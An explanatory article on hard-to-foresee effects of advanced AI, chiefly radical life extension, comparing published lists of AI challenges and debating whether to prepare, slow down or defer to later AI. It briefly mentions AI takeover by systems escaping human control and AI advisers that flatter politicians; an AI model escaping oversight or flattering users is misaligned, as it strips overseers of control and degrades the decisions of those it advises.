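# Longer human lives and other hard-to-foresee effects of advanced AI on the long-run future

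## What an unforeseen effect of AI is, and where longer life fits

An unforeseen effect of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a change to society that results from AI and that people have not thought through beforehand. Either nobody has thought of the change, or people named it long ago but never worked out its consequences. A large increase in human lifespan is the clearest example of the second kind. Biologists have discussed slowing ageing for decades, and AI might speed up the research needed to do it, but very little work exists on what a society of people who live to 150 would be like after a century or two.

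### Transformative AI and the compressed century

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends on the size of the AI's effect on the world, so the system need not resemble a human mind. An AI that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough. Superintelligence is defined by ability, and Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the word for an intellect far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking. A superintelligence would very likely be transformative, but AI well short of superintelligence could also transform the world.

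An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, and with it the rest of science and technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how one might start. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On the trends of early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5 times a year. Together, those rates would let AI labour grow 25-fold each year. While AI does a tiny share of research, this growth adds little to the total. But if AI came to contribute as much research as all human scientists, and the trends held for another year, human effort would grow by less than 5 per cent, AI effort would grow 25-fold, and total effort would be about thirteen times as large.

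A feedback loop could speed up progress further, with AI systems improving AI software and the better systems that result improving it again. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance; otherwise each round brings less than the last and progress levels off. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an accelerating loop is about as likely as not. Even without one, they think a century of technological progress would probably happen in less than a decade. That conclusion assumes that the trends last until AI matches human researchers and that research is limited by the amount of thinking available. They acknowledge that fields with slow or costly experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computational biology.

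To show what such a decade would be like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the moon landing in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not think any faster, and elections and court cases would take about as long as they do now. For the people in charge, it would be as if the century had run at its usual speed but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Effects that people would otherwise have had a generation to notice and study would arrive within a year or two of each other.

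### Three degrees of foresight

Some effects of AI have a large literature. The standard example is AI takeover, in which systems with goals of their own escape human control. Researchers have argued over how it would happen, run experiments on early signs of it, and surveyed thousands of AI specialists about how likely it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss it only briefly because others have covered it so well. An effect can be identified and studied in this sense even while people disagree sharply about its likelihood.

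A half-identified effect is a development that people have named without working out its further consequences, such as how governments, families and markets would respond. The development may be easy to describe and even to quantify.

An unidentified effect is one that nobody has thought of, so nobody can give a current example. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the technologies nobody has imagined "might be most of them", and they expect new ideas in science and philosophy to be harder to predict than new machines. In their imagined decade after 1925, for example, many of the main challenges were nowhere near foreseeable, even for someone trying hard.

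Failing to foresee an effect is different from being unsure whether it will happen. Someone who is unsure about AI takeover can still argue that its probability is 2 per cent or 40 per cent, but nobody can estimate the probability of a specific effect that nobody has identified. A foreseen effect can also have unforeseen consequences. People have at least guessed at some consequences of longer life, such as rulers who stay in office for a century, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

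People often call unidentified effects "unknown unknowns". American officers and defence contractors used the phrase as far back as the 1960s, and Donald Rumsfeld made it famous as US Secretary of Defense. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he recounts a Pentagon press briefing in early 2002 at which a journalist asked about reports that found no link between Iraq's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered by separating things we know, things we know we do not know, and "the ones we don't know we don't know". He had heard a variant in the late 1990s from William Graham, a fellow member of a commission on missile threats. The commission worried that some intelligence briefers, when they had no information about a possible activity, inferred that it was not happening. A reader of a list of AI's effects can make the same mistake by assuming that whatever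 the list leaves out will not occur.

In Rumsfeld's terms, a half-identified effect is mostly a known unknown: people can state the question and have not answered it.

### An old hope with few studies of its success

Hayflick (2011), in *The Likelihood and Consequences of “Living to 100”*, traces the hope of reversing old age to an Egyptian papyrus from 1600 BC, which gives a recipe for an ointment to turn an old man into a youth of twenty. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used repeated rounds of questionnaires to ask 82 experts in various fields about the future. The resulting forecasts included chemical control of ageing that would add fifty years to life. Reviewing the forecasts in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) noted that oral contraceptives and automated translation had arrived but control of ageing had not.

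Far fewer people have asked what would follow if longer life did arrive. According to *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?*, gerontologists proposed attacking ageing itself, rather than its separate diseases, in the mid-1950s. Scientists first formally discussed what delayed ageing would mean some two decades later, in a book on social policy and ethics by Neugarten and Havighurst. Economists have since made a start. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) describes a volume called *Coping with Methuselah*, most of whose seven essays deal with economics, with one on biology and one on ethics. Yet the anatomist Hayflick still wrote in 2011 that what would happen if the effort succeeded was "rarely addressed", although it would affect virtually every human institution.

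His own attempt was a thought experiment about a safe pill that stops ageing. He expected the rich and the politically powerful, including tyrants, to get it first. He also asked at what age a person should take it, since nobody can know which years will be their happiest until those years are over. He concluded that most of the consequences would be bad. Others reason from the same pill to the opposite conclusion, and a thought experiment cannot show who is right.

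The same pattern appears in the literature on AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention drastically longer healthy lives as a possible gain from an intelligence explosion, but none of the ten headings in their list of challenges is about longer life.

### How to measure a longer life

Life expectancy is the average number of years that people live, or have left to live, at given death rates. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* gives US life expectancy as 40 in 1860, 54 in 1915 and 78 now. The average can rise steeply even if nobody ages more slowly, because a child who survives an infection adds far more years to the total than a pensioner who survives pneumonia. Hayflick attributes the rise to public health and the decline of infectious disease, which mainly killed the young. He puts the maximum human lifespan at about 125 years and believes it has not changed for 100,000 years.

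Slower ageing would change the mortality hazard, which is the chance that a person of a given age dies within the year. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed the Royal Society that this hazard grows by a constant factor with each year of age over much of adult life. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* states that human death rates double about every 8 years of adult age. A 2009 blog post, *Your body wasn't built to last*, gives its American author's chance of dying within the year as about 1 in 3,000 at age 25, 1 in 1,500 at 33 and 1 in 750 at 42.

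The hazard at age x is roughly α·e^(βx), where α sets the overall level and β sets how fast the hazard rises with age. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives fitted values of α = 0.000058 and β = 0.085 per year for American men from 2010 to 2019. The hazard doubles every ln(2)/β years, which here is 0.693/0.085, or a little over 8. By this formula, a man's chance of dying within the year is about 1 in 575 at age 40 and about 1 in 19 at age 80.

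The same formula shows why curing diseases is so different from slowing ageing. The table gives the results for a group of men aged 40, changing one thing at a time.

| From age 40 on, the hazard … | Yearly risk at 60 | Yearly risk at 80 | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows the fitted curve | 1.0% | 5.2% | 82 |
| is half the fitted curve at every age | 0.5% | 2.6% | 90 |
| doubles every 16 years instead of every 8 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 108 |
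| stays where it is at 40 | 0.2% | 0.2% | about 440 |

Halving every risk of death would be an enormous medical success, but it would add only one doubling time, or 8 years, to life expectancy. Hayflick similarly estimated that ending deaths from cardiovascular disease, stroke and cancer would raise it only to about 93. Progress so far has also been of the first type. Vaupel's *Biodemography of human ageing* found that people now reach old age in better health, so senescence comes about a decade later than it used to, but the rate at which they then deteriorate seems not to have changed. The very long lives in the lower rows require that rate to fall, which no medicine has yet achieved in people.

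Kirkwood (2015) notes in *Deciphering death* that biologists no longer treat Gompertz's pattern as a fundamental law, because other patterns appear in other species and in advanced old age. After about age 80, recorded death rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, though faulty data may explain part of the slowdown. These limits have little effect on the comparison in the table, because the gaps between its rows are so large.

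Healthspan, as Utkus and Mitchell (2025) use the word in *Extending Healthspan in an Aging World*, is the number of years that people live free of the chronic diseases of old age. Medicine can lengthen life without lengthening healthspan by much. This is the "Faustian bargain" of the article with that title, in which people gain small amounts of extra life, most of it frail. Research on ageing could also add healthy years without delaying death. The two outcomes would have nearly opposite effects on society, since the first adds people who need care and the second adds people who can work, vote and hold office.

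Radical life extension means adding many decades or more to healthy lifespan by slowing or reversing ageing. *Tragedy and delight* uses a lifespan of 150 years as its example. A modest gain would be perhaps 30 per cent, which would raise an average lifespan of 78 years to about 101. In the early 2000s, several leading biologists told the public that nothing larger was achievable. De Grey disagreed, arguing that modest success in science tends to attract the effort needed for further progress. According to the review *The Continuum of Aging and Age-Related Diseases*, medicine is relatively ready to slow ageing within the current limits of lifespan, but not to rejuvenate the body beyond them. A modest gain would continue a trend that pension funds and hospitals have already dealt with for a century. Radical life extension has no precedent, and its unexamined consequences are more likely to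 be large.

### What people propose to do, and where they part

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments and AI companies to prepare now, partly through general measures, such as better decision-making, that would help even with effects nobody has predicted. Others would leave most of the preparation to later AI, which should be far better at it than people are today. Some would slow AI down to give institutions time to notice one effect before the next arrives. Others would speed it up, because people die of old age in every year of delay. Some philosophers hold that nobody can weigh effects that nobody has thought of, and that unforeseen effects therefore give no clear reason to speed up, slow down or prepare.

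Part of the disagreement is about whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, whether a choice is good depends on what it does to people who already exist, so a treatment for ageing that arrives twenty years late is a catastrophe. The delay may be well worth accepting on an impersonal view, which also includes all possible future people, if it lowers the risk of losing the whole future.

Evidence could help answer many of the remaining questions. The case for hurrying is weak if AI cannot greatly lengthen the lives of people alive today. The case for caution about longer life is stronger if dictatorships end mainly when dictators die, or if new ideas win acceptance only as people who hold the old ones die. Effects on population, work and wealth could count for or against longer life. Preparation is worthwhile only if people can foresee to some extent what a technology will do, or if general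 measures work without such foresight.

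## Other large effects that have been named, and how complete the lists are

Much longer life is one of many large changes that people expect from advanced AI. Several writers have tried to list the changes whose effects could last for centuries, and three of their lists are broad enough to compare. Comparing them gives some idea of how much people have overlooked.

### How the writers chose what to list

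In 2022 two researchers surveyed papers on AI's effects on society. They included effects that could alter the risk of a global catastrophe or human extinction, fix some feature of the world for an extremely long time, or make the world better or worse at every later date. They grouped these effects into five areas: scientific progress, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, the ways people form beliefs and solve problems, and the values that steer the future. Because the survey drew on existing papers, it has the same gaps as the literature. For example, the researchers had trouble finding work on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way. They mentioned slower or reversed ageing in one sentence, as a change that could improve the world at every later date, and did not discuss its other possible effects.

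Karnofsky (2023), in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, asked what people should focus on if transformative AI is coming in the next few decades, apart from the fact that everything will happen sooner. He looked for issues where early action could make a large and lasting difference, and found six: AI with dangerous aims of its own, imbalances of power, the early uses of AI, new forms of life, persistent policies and norms, and the speed of development. He guessed that he had "only scratched the surface". His question also tends to exclude longer life, because if medicine would eventually slow ageing even without AI, then AI only makes that happen sooner.

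MacAskill and Moorhouse used a numerical threshold to choose their nine challenges. A development qualifies if decisions about it change the expected value of the future (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) by at least one part in a thousand, on a scale from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. Some effects that fall far short of catastrophe qualify, such as a technology that might help a totalitarian regime to take 1 per cent of all resources permanently. But applying the threshold to an effect requires some idea of its consequences, so effects that are only partly identified are more likely to be left out.

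That may be why longer life appears only in their introduction. MacAskill included it later that year in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from the research group Forethought. He named six events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could have extremely persistent effects, one of which is the arrival of the first immortal beings.

### Effects with little precedent

Most of the listed effects resemble past events. Countries have raced to build new weapons, and dictators have used new technology to seize power. Four of the effects have much weaker precedents.

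A digital person is a computer simulation of a particular human being. It lives in a virtual environment and reacts to virtual weather or hunger as the original person would to real weather or hunger. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a record of one human brain would take about 100 terabytes, at one byte for each connection between brain cells. A few large hard drives can hold that much, but nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail and turn the scan into a working mind.

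Once one digital person existed, making another would be as easy as copying any other software. If every copy made one further copy each day, there would be more than 8 billion of them after 33 days, roughly as many as there are people on Earth. If each copy had one vote, whoever copied themselves fastest would win elections. Digital people could also run much faster than biological ones, and they would not have to age or die. Karnofsky describes how a society of digital people could become permanent. Whoever controlled the virtual environment could program it to return the whole community, including the minds of its members, to an earlier saved state whenever the ruler or the dominant religion changed, and nobody would remember the change. The same method could protect human rights permanently.

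Competition could make life worse for digital people even without a tyrant. Biological workers need some minimum of wellbeing to keep working, which limits how much competition can harm them. According to the 2022 survey, digital workers might not have this limit. Competition could push them to edit their own preferences until they cared only about work, and those who refused would lose out to those who agreed. How bad this would be depends on whether digital people are conscious. Karnofsky thinks they probably would be, while MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that nobody knows the criteria for consciousness in any kind of being. If digital people feel nothing, a world that replaced its biological people with them would have lost everything of value without any outward sign.

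Preference-shaping technology would let people choose what they or others want and believe. Parents, schools and advertisers already try to influence this, with unreliable results. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that advances in psychology, neuroscience or devices that link brains to computers could give people much finer control. Religious believers could make it much harder for themselves and their children to change their minds. Such a change would tend to last, because people who can no longer doubt a belief see no reason to restore their ability to doubt it. After ten generations, a community might still hold exactly the beliefs of its founders, whatever others had learned since.

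People could also use this technology to become more generous or more open to argument. Karnofsky hopes that many would choose to care less about being better off than their neighbours, if they could. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology to come late in an intelligence explosion and see limited value in preparing for it now, beyond having a few people who understand it. But developers can already shape the preferences of AI systems through training. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that companies will train AI to say that it likes to serve, or that it has no feelings, whether or not this is true.

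Commitment technology would let people and governments make promises that they cannot later break. Today a powerful state can abandon a treaty that is no longer useful to it. With automated armies, two states could build their machines not to carry out any order that violates the treaty, and each could check the other's machines. This would have great advantages. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse think all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but no country can be sure that the others are keeping to a ban. But a treaty could also stay in force after both sides had come to regret it. A government could also commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt its own people. If its machines then misidentified an accident as an attack, nobody could stop the retaliation.

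Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it technically possible to record a detailed set of values without error and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This would be value lock-in, where one set of values or one regime becomes fixed for a very long time.

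In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that anything would last forever. He argues that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. But a billion years is over three thousand times as long as our species has existed, so the objection does little to make lock-in less serious. A stronger reason for doubt is that people may never choose to build such institutions, since Finnveden and colleagues claim only that they would be feasible.

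The last of the four is a conceptual discovery that overturns accepted ideas in physics or ethics. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several subjects where this could happen, including quantum gravity, consciousness and population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people). AI might make rapid progress on some of these questions, since they depend mostly on reasoning. If it found a convincing theory of consciousness which showed that billions of AI systems already in use can suffer, governments might have to give them legal protection, and industries that relied on them might have to close or change completely.

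Discoveries like this could also undermine the lists themselves. Infinite ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes if the universe contains infinitely many people. If it turned out that nobody can add up value across such a universe, a threshold of one part in a thousand of the future's value would no longer make sense. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the biggest risk may be that society ignores important new ideas, either out of inertia or because people have learned to distrust anything an AI argues for. Heliocentrism and the theory of evolution are partial precedents. Both disrupted the social order, but they took decades to gain general acceptance, and an intelligence explosion might not allow that much time.

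### AI companions as a test of the lists

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. They are a useful test because their use is now widespread enough to measure. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. In the United States, 27 per cent of adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social ties with chatbots, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

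Neither the 2022 survey nor Karnofsky mentioned AI companions. MacAskill and Moorhouse mentioned them once, in a passage on the moral status of AI. They expected demand for companions and romantic partners to push companies to build AI that acts as if it has feelings, which would make it harder for society to judge whether it really does. They did not discuss how companions might affect friendship, marriage or birth rates.

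This is a clear failure only if those effects turn out to be large and lasting, and so far the evidence for that is weak. About 93 per cent of the young people in the Gallup survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but as Gault notes, the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link. They also could not tell whether AI companions replace human friends or add to them. Opinions of the companions differed between countries, with almost half of the young Australians who had one rating the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland.

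For now, AI companions are a half-identified effect, much like longer life. One example, especially one picked with hindsight, cannot show how often the lists fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse did foresee, for instance, that AI systems acting on people's behalf would raise questions about who is liable for the harm they cause. But companions do show that a list of high-stakes effects can omit a change in the daily lives of very many people, even though the technology was already on sale when the lists were written.

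### Estimating what is missing

If two people list effects of AI independently, the overlap between their lists suggests how many effects there are in total. Biologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If they later catch 50 fish and 10 of those have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 500.

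The table matches Karnofsky's six issues with the nine challenges.

| Karnofsky | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | AI takeover |
| Power imbalances | Power-concentrating mechanisms |
| Early applications of AI | Epistemic disruption (changes in how people reason and form beliefs) |
| New life forms | AI agents and digital minds |
| Persistent policies and norms | Value lock-in mechanisms |
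| Speed of development | No matching heading |
| No matching heading | Destructive technologies; space governance; competitive pressures; abundance |

Five items appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, Karnofsky should have named about the same share of the nine challenges (5/9) as of all effects (6/N, where N is the total). Setting these shares equal gives N = 6 × 9 / 5 = 10.8, or about 11 effects. Together the two lists contain 6 + 9 − 5 = 10 different items, so only about one effect would be missing.

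This estimate is far too low, because the lists are not independent. The writers have read much of the same work and each other's. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Karnofsky on AI safety policy, and the 2022 survey takes its account of digital people largely from his earlier essays. Karnofsky, MacAskill and Moorhouse all draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People who have read the same things tend to think of the same effects and overlook the same ones, which increases the number of matches and so lowers the estimate. If there were 40 large effects, two independent lists of this length would share only one or two on average, but lists by two writers with similar backgrounds could easily share five.

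The number of matches is also a matter of judgement. Karnofsky's heading on policies and norms is about attitudes that happen to last, such as concern for animals, while the heading on value lock-in is about technologies that make values last. If these don't count as a match, the lists share four items and the estimate rises to 13.5. The topic of early applications of AI is also broader than epistemic disruption. Without that match either, the estimate is 18 effects, of which the lists contain 12. A more generous reader could match all six of Karnofsky's issues, since MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the speed of development elsewhere in their paper. The estimate would then be 9 effects, with none missing from the lists.

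Capture-recapture can estimate only the number of animals that had some chance of being caught. Fish that live too deep for the net never appear in either catch, so the formula leaves them out. Similarly, an effect that depends on a science nobody has invented had no chance of appearing on any of these lists. At best, the method estimates how many effects writers of this kind could have thought of at the time.

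### Effects in combination

The effects on a list can also combine, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the list. Nine developments form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, and adding longer life as a tenth makes 45 pairs. The nine headings are also broad. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe about 35 separate developments under them, which form about 600 pairs.

Many of these pairs probably interact very little, but some interactions matter a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the challenges will interact and give two examples. Putting all work on advanced AI into a single project could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also concentrate power. Giving rights to digital beings could reduce their reasons to seize power by force, but it could also rule out some methods of keeping AI under control. Someone studying only one of the problems involved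 could easily miss these tradeoffs.

Very few of the other pairs have had this much attention. One example is binding commitments and conceptual discoveries. If the major powers signed an unbreakable treaty on the treatment of digital minds, and researchers worked out ten years later which of those minds can suffer, the discovery would come too late to change the treaty. Longer life also combines with several items on the lists. An ageless ruler could have an automated army, and people who had fixed their own beliefs could have several centuries to act on them.

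## Prepare now, slow down, or leave it to later AI

Nobody can study every combination of AI's effects in advance or list the effects that nobody has thought of. People who accept this still disagree about whether to leave the surprises to later AI, prepare for them now or slow AI down.

### Leaving the problems to later AI

Karnofsky describes a simple case for waiting in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, although he does not accept it. On this view, AI mainly speeds up science and technology. People will do the same good and bad things they would have done without AI, so the future will be much the same but arrive sooner. Strange things could happen on the way, but that would be true without AI too. Many risks are hard to predict now and will be easier to respond to when they appear, so AI calls for no special preparation.

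Longer life seems to fit this argument. If medicine would have slowed ageing by 2150 without AI, governments would have had to rethink pensions by then anyway. They would also have known far more about the treatment than anyone does today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, and also reject, a stronger version that depends on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intended to give it. Many of the challenges on their list would arise only after superintelligence exists. On this view, if the superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and the other challenges will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them, so alignment is the only problem people need to work on beforehand.

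They agree with this reasoning in some cases. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value today. The work will help only the patients treated before the AI arrives, because after that the AI's discoveries will far outnumber those made by hand. Similarly, an economist could spend five years designing a pension system for people who live to 150, and a later AI might produce a better one in an afternoon.

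Karnofsky has doubts about early preparation. For example, some people want governments to introduce a universal basic income now, in case AI causes mass unemployment. He is unsure how large a problem unemployment will be, and he does not see why the reform would be easier to pass today than after many people have lost their jobs. He also doubts that anyone can yet give a reliable answer about which digital beings should have rights. He feels most confident in two very broad ideas, that it would be bad if AI defeated humanity and that it would be good if good decision-makers made the key decisions.

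But the claim that AI would bring the same future sooner assumes that everything speeds up together. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". So the same technology could have led to a very different history if it had arrived faster.

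### Reasons to start early

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several conditions under which people should not leave a problem to superintelligence. One is that the problem arrives before the AI that could help solve it. For instance, AI might damage public debate before anyone can use AI to repair it. A small group could also use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence might know how to restore democracy, but the group would control the superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

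People can sometimes postpone a problem until advanced AI can help solve it. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, and later use superintelligence to help them work out how to share other star systems.

Another condition is that the best opportunity to deal with a problem comes long before the problem itself. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. If the next one lasts as long, it will still apply in the 2080s, when companies may be mining asteroids.

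Time lags are another reason to start early. AI may draft a treaty in seconds, but governments will still need years to negotiate it. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their jobs for several years, and replacing them can take months or longer. If the fastest part of an intelligence explosion lasts a year or two, the people in charge at the beginning will probably still be in charge at the end. They may not have time to learn the basics of AI once the explosion has started.

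Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a veil of ignorance. In their example, the United States and China agree that whoever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose one country has a 20 per cent chance of winning everything, and the agreement would guarantee it 20 per cent. Its expected share is the same either way, but resources are usually worth less to people the more they already have. If their value grows with the square root of the share, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Both countries can therefore gain by agreeing before the race is over. Afterwards, the winner would no longer want to sign, because it would be giving up part of what it already has. The agreement would also need a way to hold the winner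 to its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit would be very hard.

The same applies within a country. Today almost all Americans might agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it is clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have a reason to oppose any limits, and more power to do so.

Finally, early work can change when people get help from AI, what kind of help they get and who gets it. Collecting good data on a subject could make AI useful for it a few months sooner. If AI labour grows 25-fold a year, as it would on the trends of early 2025, a three-month head start would give people about 2.2 times as much of it at any given time. Governments can also change procurement and data privacy rules that would otherwise stop officials from using the best AI during a crisis.

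The AI's character matters because an adviser that flatters politicians could make their decisions worse. Developers can decide now whether their AI should challenge its users' views, and what it should do if a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want as many people as possible to have access to AI advice, except on dangerous subjects such as designing biological weapons. If only a few people have access to AI advice, others may be unable to hold them to account.

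These conditions are a good answer to the claim that alignment is the only problem worth working on early. An AI can be perfectly aligned with a dictator, and even an aligned AI cannot reopen a negotiation that ended before anyone built it. But the conditions do not resolve Karnofsky's doubt about whether people can design policies today that will still be useful in a very different world.

### Measures for effects that nobody has named

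People can't check these conditions for an effect nobody has thought of, because they can't tell whether it will arrive early or whether the opportunity to deal with it is about to disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put general improvements in decision-making first among their proposals. They argue that these would help with many challenges at once, including "unknown unknowns", which are very hard to prepare for in any other way.

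They reason that an unforeseen effect usually becomes visible eventually. The outcome then depends on how quickly people notice it, how well they understand it and whether the people in charge respond sensibly. A hospital with spare beds and good doctors will cope better with a new disease even if nobody predicted it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, so that officials are already using them when events speed up. They also propose letting civil servants who do sensitive work use the most powerful models, which they could not easily do in Britain or the United States in 2025. They suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise, each step might seem too small to justify a response. The researchers could form a union and refuse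 to work for companies that cross certain lines. They would have to do this soon, because they will lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs.

One weakness of general measures is that some effects may do permanent damage before anyone notices them. Good forecasting tools could also help a bad government as much as a good one. Judging how well general measures have worked in past crises requires historical evidence.

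### Pensions, term limits and access to treatment

People have already identified longer life as a possible effect of advanced AI, so they can check it against each of the conditions. The table does this for three kinds of law that a large increase in lifespan would affect.

| Reason to start early | Pension law | Term limits | Rules on access to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem arrives before AI can help | Unlikely | Possible, if someone uses AI to take power before treatments exist | Unlikely |
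| The opportunity closes early | Slowly, as more people retire with a pension promised for life | Yes, once leaders expect to live much longer | Yes, once a company or country owns a treatment |
| Action takes years | Yes | Yes, especially if it needs a change to the constitution | Yes, for an international agreement |
| Agreement is easier before people know who will gain | Only slightly, since people already know their age | Yes | Yes |
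| Early work improves advice from AI | Yes, through better data on health and work in old age | Yes, if AI refuses to help leaders evade the limits | Yes, if patients and poor countries can use it too |

AI will probably be good at law and economics before it can slow ageing, because new drugs, unlike draft laws, need long trials. Governments should therefore be able to use AI to redesign pensions by the time longer lives make it necessary.

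They would also have some time after the treatment arrived. Suppose people draw a pension for 20 years on average, and the number who retire each year equals the number of pensioners who die. About one pensioner in twenty then dies each year. Even if the treatment prevented all these deaths from tomorrow, the number of pensioners would take about 20 years to double. The right pension age would also depend on whether the treatment added healthy years or frail ones, which nobody knows yet. Most of the work on pensions can wait. But a law that automatically raises the pension age as people live longer would be a sensible precaution now, because it would be useful even if lifespans grew only slightly.

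Legislators should pass term limits before a treatment that slows ageing arrives. A judge appointed for life at 50 might serve for 30 years today, but would serve for a century if people lived to 150. No sitting leader can now expect to rule for that long, so legislators can debate a limit without taking a century of power from anyone in particular. After a treatment arrives, the people with the power to pass a limit may be the ones with the most to lose from it. Term limits have some value even if nobody ever slows ageing. However, a strong enough ruler can abolish them, and how much they would achieve also depends on how often bad rule ends only because the ruler dies.

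Detailed rules on access can wait, because whether patients should get the treatment by age, by need or by lottery depends on whether it is a cheap pill or a yearly operation. But countries would find it easier to agree now than later that everyone should eventually have access, because none of them knows yet which will develop the treatment. This is the same kind of bargain as the one between the United States and China.

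### Seeing effects too late to change them

The case for slowing down starts from a problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, that the British researcher David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) quotes his argument that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life. By the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often so much a part of the economy and society that it is extremely difficult to control.

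According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology becomes harder to control because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it. Cars are a common example. In 1908 nobody could have foreseen smog, leaded petrol and the other problems that cars would cause. The problems are now obvious, but millions of people live where they cannot get to work without a car.

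Longer life would be an extreme case. Early trials of a life-extending treatment might involve a few thousand volunteers, too few to visibly affect politics or the housing market. By the time such effects appeared, hundreds of millions of people might need the treatment to stay alive. A government could hardly withdraw it then the way it can ban leaded petrol, because people would die without it.

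The pacing problem is that technology can change faster than laws and institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times as fast, a one-month delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now.

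In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that AI took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, because of this progress, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

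Slowing AI down would reduce the pacing problem, because institutions would have more time to adapt to each change. It would help less with the Collingridge dilemma, which applied to cars even though they spread over several decades. Extra time helps with that dilemma only if people study a technology's effects before they come to depend on it.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research done by AI could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, since competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

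The statement is mainly about control of AI systems, but one signatory's comment applies to social effects too. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at the company Inherent, wrote that the benefits of AI depend on understanding the ways many people use advanced systems together, and that this understanding takes time.

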